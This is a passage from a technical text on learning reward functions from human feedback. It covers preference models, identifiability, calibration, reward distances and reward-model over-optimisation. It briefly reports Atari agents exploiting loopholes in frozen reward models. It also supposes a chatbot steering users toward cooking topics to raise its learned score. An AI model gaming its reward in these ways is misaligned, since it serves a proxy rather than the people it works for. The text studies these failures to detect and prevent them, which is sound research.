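where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. The robot starts with $V^* = -5$. After two steps towards the goal it has $V^* = -3$, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it has $V^* = -7$, so its regret is 4. The regret model replaces the gap in summed reward with the gap in regret, and predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

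Knox and colleagues tested both models with online workers, who learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game and then compared short clips of a van on a grid. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for people's actual choices of 57% under the regret model and 54% under the summed-reward model.

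The learned policies differed more. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. Both models always did so with about 180 or more, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the clip pairs to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than random driving.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. It also assumes that they judge decisions rather than luck, so they should still consider a lottery ticket a bad purchase if it wins. The main practical difficulty is that the optimal value function $V^*$ changes with every candidate reward, so exact training would require solving a new planning problem at each step. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ from a set of policies computed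 in advance.

If people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by summed reward, the learned score measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring action can still behave well where it was trained. But the score depends on the layout of the surroundings, so the robot may choose badly after someone moves the goal.

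The distinction disappears for complete trajectories that start in the same place and have predictable results, such as the four coffee routes. It also matters little when raters compare a language model's finished responses to the same prompt.

People's standards also depend on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar delivery game to try to steer people towards one model or the other. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward made their answers fit the matching model better, and so did teaching them to calculate it (p < 0.01 in all four cases). Training people to use regret also produced better reward functions, but training them to use summed reward did not. When people learned the method in one game and then judged another, the summed-reward training carried over but the regret training did not, perhaps because participants were tired. Rewording the question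 helped only in some settings. A team can choose its question to suit its model, but it should test whether the wording has the intended effect.

### When a wrong model still gives the right order

A model can fail a test of fit and still rank items correctly. The Bradley-Terry model had a significant misfit on the three answers at the start of this section, but its fitted scores ranked them in an order that agreed with all three majorities. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if every pair appears equally often, the better item wins more of its comparisons and gets the higher score, whatever the shape of the curve relating score differences to win probabilities.

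Disagreement can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, under a mild further condition. That assumption about deviations is plausible when raters differ mainly in small matters of taste. It fails for X and Y, where a large minority strongly objects to one response.

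A poor fit can still matter for reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. For the three answers, the fitted gap between A and C is 0.82, while the direct comparisons imply 0.41 and the other two pairs together imply 1.79. A policy trained on these scores could favour A too much or too little.

A simple check is to give some pairs more weight, such as those between the leading items, and refit the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the scores should change only within their margin of error. If a different item takes the lead and chance doesn't explain the change, as with X, Y and Z, the result depends on which pairs the team chose to show. The team should then find out who disagrees and how much they stand to lose.

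## What the feedback leaves undetermined, and how to test a learned reward

Even if people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and gave unlimited answers, multiple reward functions would predict those answers equally well. The software's prior or starting values would then determine which one training returns. A reward is identifiable from a kind of feedback only if no other reward function predicts the same feedback.

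Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons alone also cannot separate the scale of the reward from β.

### Potential shaping and other hidden changes

Demonstrations leave more freedom when a task has several steps. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its potential, and let γ be the discount factor. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

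$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Suppose γ = 1 and a route passes through three states with potentials of 0, 5 and 0. Shaping adds 5 to the first step and subtracts 5 from the second, so the return stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

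The reward can also vary without changing behaviour when actions have random results. Suppose the coffee robot pushes a door that opens half the time and sticks half the time. A reward of 4 for opening and 0 for sticking averages the same as a reward of 2 for each, so both explain the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this change S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They worked out which changes to the reward leave each kind of feedback the same, assuming unlimited data and people whose behaviour fits the model exactly.

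| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for steps out of reach |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, plus the overall scale and possibly more |
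| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Any potential shaping; S′-redistribution; rewards for steps out of reach |
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |

Comparisons are more informative when people sometimes make errors, because the error rate shows the size of the reward gap. If an owner picks route C over route D 77% of the time, we can infer a reward gap of 1.2 at β = 1, whereas an owner who always picks C shows us only that C is better. Inferring the gap's size this way depends on the errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly.

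The first row of the table is also optimistic because it allows questions that compare a single step with no step at all, which would fix the level of the reward. Contractors usually compare two clips of equal length, so a constant added to every step cancels out of the comparison.

### What combining the sources removes

A reward that fits both the demonstrations and the comparisons must lie in both sets. As before, if the coffee robot's owner always takes the best route and demonstrates C, neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other. If the owner also prefers B to A, without error, clearance must have the larger weight, so its weight is between 1 and 1.5 times the other. Repeating the same demonstration and comparison doesn't narrow this range.

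Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of feedback together always determine more about the reward than either does alone, provided each is affected by some change to the reward that doesn't affect the other. But they add that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. For example, if behaviour is Boltzmann-rational, unlimited demonstrations of the four coffee routes reveal every difference in return, and so do unlimited comparisons, but neither reveals the constant added to all the returns. Feedback from several environments can remove more of the ambiguity, because a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment may affect it in another.

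Comparisons can rule out a constant reward, which remains in Kim and colleagues' sets no matter how many demonstrators they add. A constant reward predicts an even split between any two trajectories of equal length, so a clear majority for one of them rules it out.

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same decision. On the original desk, C is the best route for every ratio between 1 and 1.5. If the owner moves the furniture and opens a route with features (0.2, 0.95), that route beats C only when the ratio is above 1.14, so the feedback no longer determines which route is best.

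In a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback determine enough about the reward to find an optimal policy. The exception is error-free comparisons when actions have random results, because these comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes. For example, returns of 0, 1 and 1.5 put three outcomes in the same order as returns of 0, 1 and 10. But a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has an expected return of 0.75 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the middle outcome is better than the coin flip only in the first case.

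Two rewards that differ by S′-redistribution can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose that going round the door is worth 3. While the door sticks half the time, pushing it is worth 2 under both versions of the reward, so the robot goes round. If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, pushing is worth 4 under one version and still 2 under the other, so the robot pushes the door only under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the results of an action have changed, the learned reward for that action may take any value. Their proof assumes that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

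The free constant for each prompt is harmless when the prompt is fixed and the policy only chooses a response, but it matters when software adds or compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model scores all answers about cooking 3 points higher than answers about tax. A chatbot trained on the total score of a conversation could raise that total by steering users towards cooking. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring tenth of a data set would keep too many cooking answers.

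### Held-out accuracy and the limit set by disagreement

The easiest test is to measure how often the reward model scores the response a person preferred above the other one, using comparisons held out of training. With 1,000 comparisons and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

People disagree, so the result should be compared with the highest accuracy any model could reach. Collecting three judgements per pair and averaging the size of the majority overstates that limit. On pairs where people are evenly split, the majority among three judges averages 75%, although no model could predict a new person's answer more than half the time. A fairer benchmark is the accuracy of predicting each judge's answer from the answers of the others.

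The choice of test pairs can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy they were about to train and from other models. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was right on 76% of pairs from those models but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses was right on 63% and 66%, respectively. Accuracy on the policy's pairs is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores only the policy's responses.

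A team should also test the learned reward on pairs in which a suspected shortcut, such as length, favors the wrong answer, because ordinary held-out pairs usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

### Calibration

Suppose a team wants to check whether predicted probabilities match people's choices. It sorts 400 held-out comparisons into four groups of 100 by the predicted probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring response.

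| Average prediction | People who agreed | Gap | Prediction after halving every score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 2 points | 53% |
| 70% | 60% | 10 points | 60% |
| 85% | 70% | 15 points | 70% |
| 95% | 81% | 14 points | 81% |

The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error. Here it is about 10 points. Each observed percentage has a standard error of four or five points, so chance could explain the gap in the first row but not the gaps in the last two.

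Halving every score difference corrects the predicted probabilities without changing which response scores higher, so accuracy stays at 66%. The correction still affects training, because training on scores twice as large as they should be has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. The team should choose the correction on one set of held-out answers and check it on another.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration error of public reward models on picking the best of four responses. The well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the match was imperfect, so calibration and accuracy need separate tests.

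Questions with several right answers test calibration in another way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good model scores every colour of the rainbow above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise training would push the policy towards one particular colour more strongly than towards being correct.

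### Predicting one source from the other

A team with both kinds of feedback can fit a reward to one and test it on the other. Suppose the coffee robot learns weights of (0.5, 1.5) from comparisons. At β = 1, those weights predict that the owner will demonstrate A 16% of the time, B 43%, C 32% and D 10%. In 40 demonstrations, the owner takes A 14 times, B 6, C 16 and D 4. The average loss is 1.47 per demonstration, worse than the 1.39 from giving each route a probability of 25%.

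Lowering β for the demonstrations hardly helps. The best value, about 0.2, reduces the loss only to 1.38. Clumsiness alone therefore doesn't explain why the demonstrations lean towards the laptop while the comparisons favour staying clear of it. The owner's hand may drift, or the owner may want the robot to be more careful than they are. Showing the owner one of their own demonstrations next to a wider route would help to separate these explanations. A joint fit would have hidden the conflict by producing weights in between.

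Potential shaping can also make the test fail, even when nothing is wrong with either source. In the previous section's example, a clip of a robot moving towards its goal and a clip of it moving away had the same summed reward, so the original reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. Shaping that reward with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal gives the regret model's score. The shaped reward explains demonstrations just as well, but it predicts that people will nearly always choose the first clip. Comparing complete trajectories with the same start and end avoids the problem.

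### Distances between reward functions

In a simulation, where the true reward is known, researchers can measure how far a learned reward is from it. Measuring the distance between the two sets of numbers gives misleading results. Over the four coffee routes, the Euclidean distance between the returns under "balanced" and "speed" is 1.41. The distance between the returns under "balanced" and under weights of (2, 2) is larger, at 1.85, even though both put the routes in the same order.

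EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, first removes any potential shaping:

$$C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r(s', A, S') - r(s, A, S') - \gamma r(S, A, S')\right]$$

$S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after this step, the distance is

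$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If each coffee route counts as a single action, the distance is 0 between "balanced" and its doubled version, 0.47 between "balanced" and "speed", and 0.83 between "speed" and "caution".

Because EPIC draws the two states of each step independently, it includes impossible steps, such as a robot crossing a room in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such steps, and proposes a distance called DARD that uses the environment's dynamics.

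Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove S′-redistribution. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than the average result of a fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(r)(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[r(s, a, S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

It then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimizing one reward in place of the other. The bounds contain constants that the theorems do not specify, so a distance of, for example, 0.2 does not translate into a particular loss.

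Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for this version of STARC. An unsuitable norm reduced the correlation for an EPIC-style distance to 0.05. In a continuous robot-arm task, sampling error inflated the estimated distances. Two equivalent rewards should have had a distance of 0 but came out at 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite one. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so they are better for ranking rewards than for deciding whether one is close enough.

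With human feedback there is no true reward to measure against. A team can instead compare the rewards learned from two halves of its data, or a reward learned from demonstrations with one learned from pairwise comparisons. A large distance between the two rewards means at least one is wrong, but they may be close only because they share the same error.

### Training a policy and judging the result

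The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and ask people who gave none of the training answers to compare its behaviour with the starting policy's. This is also the most expensive test, and a poor result may come from the reinforcement learning rather than the reward. People should judge the policy at several stages of training, because its performance can rise and then fall while the learned score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it also happened when Atari agents exploited loopholes in frozen reward models.

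Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy's responses against a proxy and recorded the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

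If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to rationality. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 responses, and falls back to its starting level at a divergence of 16. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to $n$ = 60,000.

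Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold score at nearly the same divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

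Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Optimizing the proxy then yields half the predicted gain, but true quality keeps rising. It falls only if the errors have a different distribution, or if the policy has moved to responses where the proxy no longer tracks quality.

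Direct preference optimization and similar methods have the same problem, even though they don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

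Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry information only about the responses in them, at most $2M$, and the best of $m$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above average. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

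The limit therefore rises slowly with more data. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in proportion to $\ln(pM)$. This is hard to turn into a number because nobody can measure $p$ directly. Even with $p = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, their results show only that more divergence stops helping at some point between 6.7 and 13.3.

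### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Training a policy for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy. Whether that works depends on how they will use the model. The benchmark RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

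For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was much less useful. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies, except when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models or the reward model had trained on different prompts. In those cases performance dropped sharply, even if the benchmark score was high. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

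Part of the explanation, according to Razin and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning depends on score differences among the responses the policy is likely to produce. If those responses all score nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The researchers call the spread of these scores reward variance and prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The researchers first put all models on the same scale, so multiplying every score by a constant does not help a model that separates only unlikely responses.

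They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The table gives correlations with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
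| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures do not mean that accuracy is harmful. The comparison covers only a handful of models, and one was artificial, with perfect accuracy and compressed scores. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because an inaccurate reward model leads to over-optimisation sooner.

Other studies also find that reward model benchmark scores are weak predictors of downstream performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the performance of policies trained on them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the two alternatives it tested did worse.

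*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of their verdicts and the quality of the trained policy. On one data set, scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.95. The accuracies on that data set were all between 73% and 76%, so accuracy alone could hardly be used to distinguish the models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to ranking errors that would harm training. This usually improves the correlation, though it can remain weak.

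### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy is far below what other judges achieve | Too little data, or a starting model that is too weak | Train on half the data and see how much accuracy falls |
| Accuracy is high on old pairs but low on the policy's current responses | The policy has moved away from the training data | Collect comparisons of current responses and retrain |
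| Accuracy is good but predictions are too confident | Scores are too large for the noise in people's answers | Rescale the differences and repeat the calibration table |
| Accuracy falls when length or colour no longer matches quality | The model relies on a shortcut | Compare pairs that differ only in the suspected feature |
| A reward fitted to comparisons predicts demonstrations badly | Wrong β, biased steering, people who want something other than they show, or potential shaping | Refit β, then have people compare their own demonstrations with alternatives |
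| Two rewards fit the data equally well but lead to different choices in a new environment | The feedback does not determine the reward there | Ask for comparisons or demonstrations in the new environment |
| High scores cluster on certain prompts | Each prompt has a free constant | Subtract each prompt's average score, or compare responses across prompts |
| The learned score hardly rises during training | Low reward variance, or a fault in the reinforcement learning | Measure the spread of scores on the policy's own responses |
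| The learned score rises while people's ratings fall | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier stage of training and collect comparisons of the later responses |
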